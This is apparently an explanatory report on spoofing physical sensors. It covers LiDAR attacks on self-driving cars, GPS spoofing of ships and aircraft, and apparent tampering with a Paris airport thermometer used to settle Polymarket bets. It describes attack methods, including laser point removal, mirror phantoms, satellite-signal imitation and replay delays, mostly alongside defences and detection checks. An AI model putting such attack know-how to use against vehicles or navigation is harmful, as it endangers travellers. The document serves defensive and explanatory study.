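Some attacks need no laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors to hide a traffic cone from a LiDAR sensor and to create phantom obstacles, which made a test vehicle running Autoware brake unnecessarily. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, created gaps in the point cloud that detection models classified as a car. This worked in up to 100% of simulated cases at 11 to 21 metres, and in 98% to 100% of physical tests at 10 metres, depending on the model. The models were trained on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives in which 332 of the 28,242 labelled cars contain no LiDAR points. Models trained on other data may be less vulnerable. The researchers also designed a defence that stopped all of the attacks in their tests.

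### Whether other sensors would have corrected the error

Most self-driving cars also have cameras, and many have radar. Sensor fusion combines data from these sensors and the LiDAR, so that one sensor can make up for another's mistakes. For example, a laser that hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR doesn't change the camera's image of that pedestrian.

Whether a car benefits from having cameras as well as LiDAR depends on how its software combines the two. Cao and colleagues tested three camera-LiDAR systems on recorded scenes with 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. To imitate the attack, they deleted LiDAR points from the scenes but left the camera images unchanged.

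| Fusion system | Pedestrians found, before and after removal | Vehicles found, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73%, 4% | 72%, 6% |
| AVOD | 80%, 3% | 82%, 8% |
| Autoware's fusion | 63%, 0% | 44%, 0% |

Autoware's result follows from its rule of confirming an object only if the camera's detection and the LiDAR's detection overlap by at least half. When an attack hides an object from the LiDAR, the system drops the object even if the camera has detected it. The same rule would help against phantom obstacles, because the camera wouldn't confirm them.

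The other two systems' scores partly reflect a strict test, which counted an object as found only if the system placed an accurate three-dimensional box around it. That is hard without LiDAR because a camera is worse at judging distance. When the researchers averaged results over looser and stricter accuracy requirements, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29% of the vehicles after their LiDAR points were removed. A rough position might be enough to make a car slow down, even if it is too inaccurate to count as a detection.

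These results don't cover radar, which measures distance with radio waves and would not respond to an infrared laser. They also don't cover systems that treat disagreement between sensors as a warning. If a camera detects a person but the LiDAR shows an empty road, such a system could assume that the person is there until it has better evidence. The 60 km/h test and the Autoware vehicle both used LiDAR alone to detect objects, so neither shows how such a system would perform.

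Sato and colleagues accept that sensor fusion generally makes a car more robust, but they consider it far from a sufficient defence. They point out that the most highly automated cars rely heavily on LiDAR, and that other researchers have found ways to deceive cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Still, deceiving several kinds of sensor at once, consistently and on a moving car, would be much harder than anything attempted in these experiments.

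Research on traffic signs also suggests that attacks on single components may work less well against finished products. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, researchers in a study from the NDSS 2025 security conference tried published attacks on commercial systems that recognise traffic signs. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular product, but that success did not carry over to commercial systems in general.

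One important reason was a design the researchers call spatial memorization, in which the system stores the locations of signs it has detected. Hiding a stop sign just after the system has recognised it presumably achieves little. Memory could also prolong an error, since the system might store a false sign too. This applies to software that recognises standard signs, not to vehicle AI models that follow the words on written signs as instructions.

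### Looking for tampering in the point cloud

Stronger fingerprints would let a sensor reject more false pulses, but they would also shorten its range, because safety rules limit how much laser light it can send towards people's eyes. If the sensor divides the permitted energy among N pulses for each measurement, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it. Random timing has almost no effect on range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future sensors.

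Software can also check the point cloud before the car relies on it. The removal attack of 2023 deleted everything in one direction, including the road and the buildings behind the obstacle, which left an empty wedge in the data. Cao and colleagues wrote a test that looks for such wedges. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 scans from real ones, took about 8 milliseconds per scan, and raised a false alarm on 0.02% of more than 7,480 ordinary scenes. At ten scans a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes if it held on the road. The test can't detect attacks that add points.

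A defence against one kind of attack can make the other kind easier. An earlier program called CARLO deletes detections that seem to be phantom cars made of injected points. When a removal attack left a few genuine points on an obstacle, CARLO sometimes misclassified them as a phantom and deleted them too, so the attacker needed to remove slightly less.

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate filter for a different threat. An attacker places ordinary or specially shaped objects on or around a parked car so that detection software no longer recognises the car. The car's points are still in the data, mixed with points from the added objects, and the filter is designed to separate them.

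The filter first removes the road surface from the scan and groups the remaining points in the area ahead into clusters. If the cluster that looks most like a vehicle has no matching detection, the filter treats it as suspicious. A neural network then estimates where the surface of a hidden vehicle would be, producing 128 points for a distant vehicle with few echoes or 512 for a nearby one with many.

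The filter next measures the distance from each point in the cluster to the nearest point on the estimated surface. It deletes any point whose squared distance is more than 0.08, which means a distance of more than about 28 centimetres if the units are metres. The detection software then examines the cleaned scan as usual. A lower limit would delete parts of the real car, while a higher one would leave too much of the added objects. The researchers chose the limit during training, along with the network's other settings.

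Without the filter, the detection software found the hidden car in 11% to 26% of cases, depending on the attack. With the filter, the rate was 88% to 95% across four attacks and distances from 10 to 50 metres. The filter also worked reasonably well on unfamiliar attacks. It scored 87% to 92% when the researchers trained it on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, and 72% to 90% when they trained it only on random clusters of points.

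The researchers also tested the filter with a real LiDAR sensor on a car, using cardboard or an exercise ball to hide a parked saloon. Detection rates were 87% to 93%, but only 80% for a van. Each figure comes from 30 scans, and the researchers selected only scans in which the attack had worked.

The filter and the detection software together took less than 0.06 seconds per scan on a powerful workstation, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about one metre. On a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, they took 0.09 to 0.12 seconds, or up to two metres of travel. The group's previous method took two to three seconds, or at least 33 metres of travel. In one road test with a passing vehicle, the reported time was 0.442 seconds, about ten times longer than in the other road tests. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, busy traffic could slow the filter considerably.

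The researchers measured false alarms by driving a simulated car past four kinds of roadside object at 25 km/h. The system reported a vehicle that wasn't there in 2.1% of scans near a bus shelter, 1.3% near a billboard, 1.1% near a traffic barricade and none near a traffic drum. Some of these errors might have occurred even without the filter. At ten scans a second, 2.1% would mean a phantom vehicle about every five seconds while the shelter was in view. Object tracking would probably discard a phantom that appeared in only one scan, but several in a row could make the car brake in traffic. Because almost all the bus shelters a car passes are ordinary ones, nearly all of the filter's interventions on an ordinary journey would be mistakes.

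The filter would probably do little against a laser that removes an obstacle completely, because the filter needs points from the hidden car. However, the newer laser attacks leave randomly scattered points that rarely occur in normal driving. Sato and colleagues think software could easily detect this pattern. They recommend that a car treat it as the loss of a sensor and respond simply, for example by slowing down, although the safest response depends on the surrounding traffic.

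## False satellite-navigation signals to ships and aircraft

A satellite-navigation receiver times radio signals from satellites. Like a LiDAR sensor, which times the return of its own laser pulses, it can mistake a false signal for a real one. Researchers carried out all the laser attacks on cars, but armed forces send out false navigation signals near several conflict zones every day, and passing ships and airliners pick them up.

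### How a receiver calculates its position

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the United States. Galileo (European Union), BeiDou (China) and GLONASS (Russia) work in much the same way, and pilots and sailors often call all of them GPS.

Each GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 km above the Earth and broadcasts its own repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver stores a copy of every code and shifts the copy in time until it matches the incoming signal. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and the receiver multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal from directly overhead takes about 0.07 seconds. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

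The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so each measured distance contains the same unknown error. For satellite *i*, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + cb

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving the equations also gives it the exact time, which is why many other systems set their clocks by GPS.

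Satellite-navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and their format is public so that anyone can build a receiver. Civilian GPS signals typically have no encryption or authentication (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*). A transmitter on the ground can therefore imitate the satellites' signals and overpower them.

Receivers have a built-in check. With more than four satellites in view, a receiver can leave out one at a time and compare the positions it calculates from the rest. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials helped to produce, explains that designers intended this check to detect a single faulty satellite. If a spoofer imitates all the satellites consistently, the check does not detect the spoofing.

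### Why reports confuse jamming with spoofing

Crews usually notice jamming, which leaves a receiver with no position, but they may not notice spoofing, which gives it a wrong one. Some military units jam the genuine signals before sending false ones, so the two often occur together, and a single flight can experience both within minutes.

Many reports use "jamming" to describe spoofing as well. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports a finding of "GPS jamming" in which attackers "introduced fake signals", which is spoofing. Statistics can also mix the two. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, OPSGROUP found that spoofing and jamming incidents rose from 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. OPSGROUP's key findings give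 a rise from 300 to 1,500, with figures that cover only flights affected by spoofing.

### What the aviation figures count

The airlines' trade association, IATA, is the source of the interference figures often credited to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. ICAO credits IATA for them in its *RASG-MID Annual Safety Report 2020-2024*, and Faqir (2025) presented them for IATA at a regional safety meeting in Doha, in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*. Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services produced the estimate of 41,000 flights in one month by analysing the positions that aircraft broadcast, and passed the results to OPSGROUP.

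| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,253 | Jamming and spoofing events that airlines reported | January 2023 to September 2024 | Faqir |
| 10,497 | The spoofing events among those reports | January 2023 to September 2024 | Faqir |
| 998,073 | Losses of GPS signal in recorded flight data | January 2023 to September 2024 | Faqir |
| 41,000 | Flights whose broadcast positions showed signs of spoofing | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | OPSGROUP |
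| 2,663 | Ships with at least one sustained, physically implausible track | Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | Raymaker and colleagues |

Airlines reported 10,497 spoofing events in 21 months, while the Zurich analysis found about four times as many affected flights in a single month. Crews evidently report only a small share of spoofing, though the two datasets cover different airlines. The figure of nearly a million signal losses could overstate interference, because it counts events rather than flights and a recorded loss doesn't prove that anyone jammed the signal.

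The 41,000 flights are an estimate, and OPSGROUP warns that the true number could be much higher because the method can't detect all spoofing. That averages about 1,300 flights a day, so OPSGROUP's headline figure of 1,500 must describe the busiest part of the summer or be rounded. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Electronic Warfare* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal figure, from the same two Swiss organisations, of more than 1,100 a day in August. None of the aviation counts extends beyond September 2024, so they don't show how many flights spoofing affects now.

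OPSGROUP attributes almost all of the spoofing to military units trying to stop drones and missiles, and found no case of anyone targeting a civilian aircraft. Some evidence for this explanation comes from August 2024, when Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that its navy said Russian forces were using to spoof ships. Data from SkAI and another company, Spirent, showed that spoofing in the area then fell significantly.

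### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports no injuries, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars.

Large ships continually broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Before the MSC Antonia ran aground, its broadcast position jumped around and was at one point about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). A shipping consultant noted in Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* that UKMTO, a British naval reporting centre, had already warned of GPS interference in the area.

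Two companies that analyse ship-tracking data blamed false signals for the grounding, according to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025). Pole Star Global concluded that spoofing was the cause, while Windward called it the likely cause. Windward had also counted more than 180 affected ships near Sudan in the first three months of the year.

The AIS record is strong evidence that the ship's receiver was producing false positions. It is weaker evidence of why the ship hit the shoal, because it doesn't show which position the crew were steering by or whether they were watching the radar. Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* reported at the time that the cause was under investigation and that the owners had not commented. Raymaker and colleagues cite that website when they attribute the grounding to spoofing. None of the sources consulted includes an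 official investigation report, so spoofing remains the probable but unconfirmed cause.

A false position can bring a ship close to disaster even when nobody has attacked it. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna (Marine Link's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024)). A traffic controller ashore saw an unusual grounding alert but dismissed it as an error (*Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, from ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator), so the crew got no timely warning.

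### 367,000 ships and 22 zones

Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, searched AIS data from more than 367,000 ships for spoofing that shifted the reported positions of many ships at once.

Their software first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicted the ship's next position from its previous speed and direction, then corrected the prediction with each new report. The software flagged a position if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay on land. It counted an episode only if at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were flagged. It then looked for places where several ships had episodes at overlapping times, and discarded cases that involved only one ship.

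This left 31 zones. In 13 of them, outside reports or the timing of a conflict supported the finding. Nine more had no outside confirmation, but the researchers considered the pattern distinctive enough to be strong evidence. These 22 are the "hot spots" in news reports. The researchers described the evidence for the remaining nine as merely suggestive.

The method raised few false alarms. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, where no spoofing had been reported, it typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand. It still found all 31 zones when the researchers changed the 5 km limit to values between 2 and 10 km. The grading of the zones is less reliable. One of the nine unconfirmed zones, in the Baltic and North Sea region, had only irregular jumps in a single short burst, which fits the paper's description of suggestive evidence.

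The number of ships counted as affected depends heavily on the definition. In the Gulf of Mexico, where many ships' reported positions jumped at the same moment on 31 December 2024, the strict definition gives 13 ships and the loosest gives 1,196. The study also misses spoofing that shifts a ship's reported position by less than 5 km or lasts less than half an hour.

AIS data can't locate a transmitter, and the researchers present their explanations of who was responsible as hypotheses. Off Gaza, the reported positions of dozens of ships jumped to Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with heavy fighting. OPSGROUP had found that, from late August 2024, aircraft near Cyprus mostly appeared to be at the same airport. Ships and aircraft provide separate evidence of the same false position. No sailor would believe that a ship was at an airport, so the ships were probably not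 the target.

In January 2025, false ship tracks in the Red Sea followed the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's false track in May, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. This is good evidence that a single source operated over several months, but it doesn't identify the operator.

Some ships falsify their own AIS broadcasts while their GPS works correctly. The sanctioned oil tanker Hyperion appeared at false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the route had no problems. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably done this. People in the port could still see the tanker, so the deception was aimed at distant regulators and insurers who rely on tracking data. Switching AIS off would have made those regulators and insurers suspicious.

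### Long Beach and northern Europe in 2026

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages by radio. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes position jumps in AIS data from at least seven ships, including a container ship that appeared to exceed 100 knots. Another ship's AIS stopped transmitting for almost an hour. Aircraft and fixed monitoring stations also recorded anomalies, and the effects extended over more than 100 miles. All the ships reached port safely.

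The port's safety committee recorded six days later that a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward name a scheduled test at the Point Mugu military range as the most likely cause, but acknowledge that the data don't prove it. They consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but this is also uncertain. The worst jumps lasted only a few minutes, and jamming might also make a receiver report brief, erratic positions.

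The interference in northern Europe in November 2026 was apparently jamming. On 9 November it affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and the North Sea, including seven that had navigation problems on their approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport but landed safely with help from controllers. Dutch air traffic control considered deliberate jamming plausible, according to an Aviation24.be report that RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) reproduces. RNTF, a US foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, blames Russian naval ships, but this is its own inference.

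*GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and climb before landing from another direction. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the interference. An analyst thought the jamming over Stockholm came from a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. The effects on aircraft are well documented in both waves, but there is less evidence about who was responsible.

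### How one false position spreads

An airliner's GPS receiver supplies many other systems, and OPSGROUP found that crews had no good way to disconnect it from them. For this reason, ICAO considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming. Navigation software can switch to other sources when the GPS signal disappears, but a false signal may corrupt those sources.

The flight management system calculates the aircraft's position and guides the autopilot along the route. In newer aircraft it uses whichever position source appears most accurate, and a spoofed receiver can output false data marked as excellent. The aircraft may then drift or turn off course without the crew noticing at first.

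The system can also check its position against radio beacons on the ground, whose locations it keeps in a database. But if it uses a false GPS position, it may reject the nearby beacons as too far away, which disables a check that could have exposed the false position.

False GPS signals can trigger terrain warnings when no terrain is near. The enhanced warning system compares the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a map of the ground and sounds an alarm if a mountain seems to be ahead. In March 2024, a "pull up" alarm sounded in an American Airlines Boeing 777 flying over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any terrain (Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*). Airlines reported 8,896 events involving the warning system in IATA's data. OPSGROUP considers false terrain warnings the greatest safety concern, because pilots who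 hear many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one. The older basic warning system is not affected because it measures height above the ground by radio.

A false GPS time can also disrupt text messages between pilots and controllers. The aircraft's clock takes its time from GPS, and the messages carry timestamps from that clock. If the clock jumps, the ground computer may reject the messages as too old or as coming from the future.

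The aircraft also broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft through a system called ADS-B, which takes the position only from GPS. A false position can therefore appear on another aircraft's traffic display, although the separate collision-avoidance system still shows nearby aircraft. Controllers with radar can see that the broadcast is wrong.

When a ship receives false satellite-navigation signals, its navigation system passes the false position to its Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which sends it to nearby ships and to satellites. Collision alerts that rely on AIS may then give false alarms or miss a nearby ship, and an autopilot that follows a plotted track will steer by the false position. Companies, insurers and governments receive the same data, often through automated systems, and unlike a crew they cannot check a ship's position by sight.

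Leaving the area does not always end the problem. A receiver may have stored false orbit data with a future date, which prevents the true data from replacing it. The receiver seems to recover at first because the satellites overhead are ones the spoofer didn't imitate. Hours later, when the satellites it did imitate rise, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits. OPSGROUP thinks this may explain why the recorded track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 was erratic throughout. Only a full restart that wipes the receiver's memory reliably fixes the problem.

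### Where machine learning comes in

As OPSGROUP describes them, the cockpit systems do not use machine learning. The terrain warning system looks up a position in a database and applies fixed rules, and the flight management system ranks its sources by programmed logic. AIS and ADS-B pass on the receiver's data. A Kalman filter is a statistical calculation using a model of motion chosen by an engineer, not one learned from examples.

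Machine learning is more likely to appear later in the chain, in services that analyse ship traffic, such as those of the maritime AI company Windward. Even the Georgia Tech software mostly applies fixed limits, though it groups suspicious positions with a clustering algorithm, which textbooks usually class as machine learning. A model that learns normal traffic from AIS data could learn to treat false tracks as normal if nobody removed them first, but conventional software accepts false positions just as readily.

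### Comparing GPS with other evidence

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so a transmitter can't spoof it, but small errors accumulate, typically to around a nautical mile after an hour. Comparing the inertial position with the GPS position should expose a GPS jump of 50 km at once, but would have difficulty detecting a false GPS position that moved away from the true one no faster than the inertial system normally drifts.

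The comparison also requires the inertial system to be independent of GPS. Since about 2010, many aircraft have carried hybrid systems that use GPS to correct inertial drift, which makes them more accurate normally but vulnerable to spoofing. These systems also calculate a purely inertial position, which is the one to use for the comparison. Even a self-contained system will start from the wrong place if the crew set it up on the ground with a spoofed position. *GPS spoofing*, written by Hytten for Norway's aviation authority, repeats OPSGROUP's recommendation to keep inertial navigation as a backup.

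Pilots can also check their GPS position against radio beacons, and most airports still have landing systems that don't need GPS. OPSGROUP recommends keeping enough of them. Ships' crews can measure their distance from the coast by radar, take bearings on landmarks and check the depth. RNTF promotes eLoran, a network of powerful ground transmitters. It expects a British system, which France is joining, to cover the whole North Sea.

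Receivers can also check the signal itself for signs of spoofing. A sudden rise in strength is suspicious, though a spoofer can keep the ratio of signal to noise normal. The time sent in the signal is often a better clue, because many spoofers send one that is hours wrong. Receivers can also check the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by the relative motion of satellite and receiver, which should be consistent with the aircraft's speed from other instruments. A cockpit photograph taken in Iraqi airspace shows an Airbus A320 cruising normally while its GPS gives a ground speed of zero. These checks work well against careless spoofing, but an attacker who knows about them can try to keep the false signal consistent.

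### Authenticated messages from Galileo

Galileo offers a cryptographic defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver verify that a satellite's orbit and clock data came from Galileo and that nobody changed them.

The satellite has room for only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds, so a typical 512-bit digital signature would take about 26 seconds to send. That is too slow to sign every message, so OSNMA instead sends short codes called tags and later reveals the key needed to check them.

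Galileo's operators first create a chain of secret keys. They start from a random last key and use a one-way function H to calculate each earlier one:

kᵢ₋₁ = H(kᵢ)

Anyone can calculate an earlier key from a later one, but nobody can feasibly do the reverse. The operators sign the first key in the chain, and the receiver verifies that signature with a public key it already holds. The satellite sends its navigation data with tags calculated from that data and a still-secret key, then releases the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver applies H to confirm that the key belongs to the chain, recalculates the tags and compares them with the ones it stored.

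A forger needs the key before its release. Once the key is public, new forgeries made with it will fail as long as the receiver knows it is too late to accept them. The receiver therefore needs a clock that is correct to within about 30 seconds and that a spoofer could not have reset, so an aircraft clock that follows GPS would not be suitable.

OSNMA would expose false orbit data in Galileo signals, including data that can stay in a receiver's memory for hours. But a position also depends on when each signal arrives, which OSNMA does not authenticate. An attacker can record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay, so that the data pass the check but the receiver calculates a wrong position. OSNMA also doesn't prevent jamming or cover GPS signals. A receiver that loses Galileo and continues with unauthenticated GPS without warning would lose the protection.

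The European Union declared the initial service operational in July 2025, after a public test that began in 2021. Any suitable receiver can use it for free, and manufacturers such as Septentrio and u-blox have built it into some products. EU rules also require it in the newest smart tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours and locations.

The sources consulted give no count of the ships or aircraft that use OSNMA. Airliners are probably far behind lorries in adopting it, because their receivers have long relied mainly on a single civilian GPS signal and new aviation equipment takes years to certify. In 2024, OPSGROUP noted that aircraft receivers did not yet use GPS's newer civilian frequency.

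## A weather sensor that settled bets

Galileo can authenticate the messages its satellites send, but there is no way to authenticate the air that a thermometer measures. In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded a brief, unexplained rise in temperature. The thermometer belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used its readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

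The case involves an automated payout rule, not an AI model, but an AI agent that relied on the same thermometer would have received the same wrong number.

### Two evenings in April

On 6 April the reading averaged 18°C all afternoon, then rose suddenly to 22°C at around 7 p.m., according to CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. The second spike came on 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's reading fell gradually from 18.8°C in the late afternoon to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

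Humidity plunged at about the same time. Warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a heat source near the station would have caused a drop. A gust of warm, dry air would have too, but it would probably have reached other stations. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, said the jump was "absent from every neighbouring observation" (DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, also found no such spike at other stations in the area.

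A faulty sensor could also produce a spike that no other station shows, but Météo-France evidently thought tampering was more likely. It complained to the airport police about interference with an automated data system, and told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data. It has not said what the findings were.

The hair dryer in many headlines is speculation. Weather enthusiasts suggested it on the forum of Infoclimat, a French association, and Polymarket traders joked about it online. Hallali thinks a portable heat source could have produced the readings, but that doesn't establish that one was used.

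### The winning bets

Kennedy and colleagues report two wins, of $14,000 and $20,000, or about $34,000 in total. Smaller wins described in other reports bring the total to about $40,000.

| Date | Bet on the day's highest temperature | Stake | Profit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21°C | $735 | Nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 6 April | Not 18°C | Not given | $2,200 | DL News |
| 15 April | Not 18°C | $119 | $21,398 | NPR, Insurance Journal |
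| 15 April | 22°C | $500 | More than $2,500 | DL News |

The accounts differ on some details. Kennedy and colleagues say both large wins came from bets on 22°C. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives a profit of almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, but dates the second spike to 19 April, so those figures are probably less reliable.

A winning share on Polymarket pays one dollar, so a share's price roughly shows how likely traders think the outcome is. The $119 bet returned about 180 times its stake, so traders had put the chance of that outcome at about one in 180. The bet was also 20 times larger than the bettor's typical bet, and the bettor deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

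That is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the winners touched the sensor. Someone watching the live readings could have seen the jump and bought cheap shares before other traders noticed. The reports don't include the exact times of the bets, which would help settle this. Betting totaled about $1.4 million over the two days, and each day's volume was more than double the usual, but some of that may have been traders reacting to the spikes.

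### The investigation

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ says the case showed that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block the site for promoting illegal gambling, and cited the weather bets as one example of apparent rigging.

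In a statement on 22 July, Polymarket (2026) said it was talking with the prosecutors' cybercrime unit and would contest the block. A month later it announced that it had gone to court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). None of the accounts consulted, the latest from August, reports an arrest or charge over the sensor.

### Why the bets paid out

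Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that Polymarket pays out only after someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands and the winners can collect. If somebody does, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome.

Proposals are rarely challenged. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals on all topics, or about 1%. Most undisputed proposals were presumably correct, but with so few challenges, a wrong one may be accepted without review.

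A challenge might not have helped in Paris. The bets depended on what the station recorded, and it had recorded those temperatures, so a voter who followed the rules closely would probably have approved the payout. Voters can also get the outcome wrong. In March 2025 they confirmed that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States when, as Liu and colleagues point out, no qualifying agreement existed.

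Mealha reports that Polymarket did not cancel the Paris bets or refund the losers, although it had suspended other bets while it clarified their rules. On 19 April it began settling Paris bets using readings from a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. This avoided the suspect thermometer, but the bets still depended on a single station.

A digital signature would not have stopped the payouts, because the data was authentic and unaltered, though apparently false. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, historian Jamie Pietruska describes how gamblers in St. Louis in the 1920s changed temperature reports while messenger boys carried them to newspapers. The US Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures, a rule that served roughly the same purpose as a signature. The rule would not have helped against the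 speculators who sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges, as The New York Times reported in 1871.

The risk to flights may be more serious than the bettors' losses. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and controllers use the same station's data for take-offs and landings, and that an error could be dangerous.

### Comparing the station with its neighbours

A simple check for impossible values would not have caught either spike. Météo-France's climate sheet for the airport, *Fiche climatologique*, gives an average April maximum of 15.8°C and an April record of 28.6°C, so 22°C is warm for April but not unusual.

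A better check compares the station with others nearby at the same moment. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is a good summary of the neighbours because one bad reading barely moves it. The check then calculates

z = (x − m − g) / s

where x is the station's reading, m is the neighbours' median, g is the usual gap between the two, and s is the usual spread (standard deviation) of that gap. A z of 1 is an ordinary difference, and a z of 8 is extraordinary.

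In this example for 15 April, only the airport's readings are published figures. The neighbours' readings, the usual gap of 0.1°C and the spread of 0.6°C are illustrative.

| | Before the jump | 12 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Charles de Gaulle (published) | 16.9°C | 21.9°C |
| Five neighbours (illustrative) | 16.7, 16.9, 17.1, 17.2, 17.5°C | 16.6, 16.8, 17.0, 17.1, 17.4°C |
| Neighbours' median | 17.1°C | 17.0°C |
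| Gap | −0.2°C | 4.9°C |
| z | −0.5 | 8 |

If the warmest neighbour had also read 5°C too high, the neighbours' average would have risen by 1°C, but their median would have stayed at 17.0°C.

A second check compares the change with the station's own history. Suppose its temperature usually falls by 0.2°C in 12 minutes at that time of the evening, with a spread of 0.4°C (again illustrative). The published rise of 5.0°C is then 5.2°C above normal, or 13 times the spread. This check needs no other station, but it would also flag a real change in the weather, such as a warm front, and miss a sensor that drifted slowly. Comparing the station with its neighbours handles both cases better.

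### When to hold a payment

A payout rule could hold the money whenever the gap differs from its usual value by more than a set multiple of the spread. The table shows the effect of different multiples, assuming one payout a day, the same 0.6°C spread, and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of gaps. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Hold if the gap is off by more than | Honest payouts held | Caught if tampering adds 1°C | Adds 2°C | Adds 5°C |
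|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spreads (1.2°C) | 17 a year | 37% | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 spreads (1.8°C) | 1 a year | 9% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 spreads (2.4°C) | 1 in about 40 years | 1% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 spreads (3.6°C) | Almost none | Almost none | 0.4% | 99% |

Any of these limits would almost certainly have caught a 5°C jump like the one on 15 April. They differ in which smaller changes they would catch and how often they would delay payouts to honest winners. With bets on 50 cities, a limit of two spreads would hold about 830 honest payouts a year, while three spreads would hold about 50. If there were also two 5°C cases of tampering a year, only about one in 25 holds at the three-spread limit would involve tampering. That may be acceptable if a hold delays payment by a day while someone checks other stations, but not if it cancels the bet.

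Real gaps between readings don't follow a bell curve exactly. A shower over one airport can cause a large gap without any tampering, so the table probably understates the number of honest payouts held at the higher limits. An operator would get a better estimate by applying the rule to several years of past readings and counting the holds.

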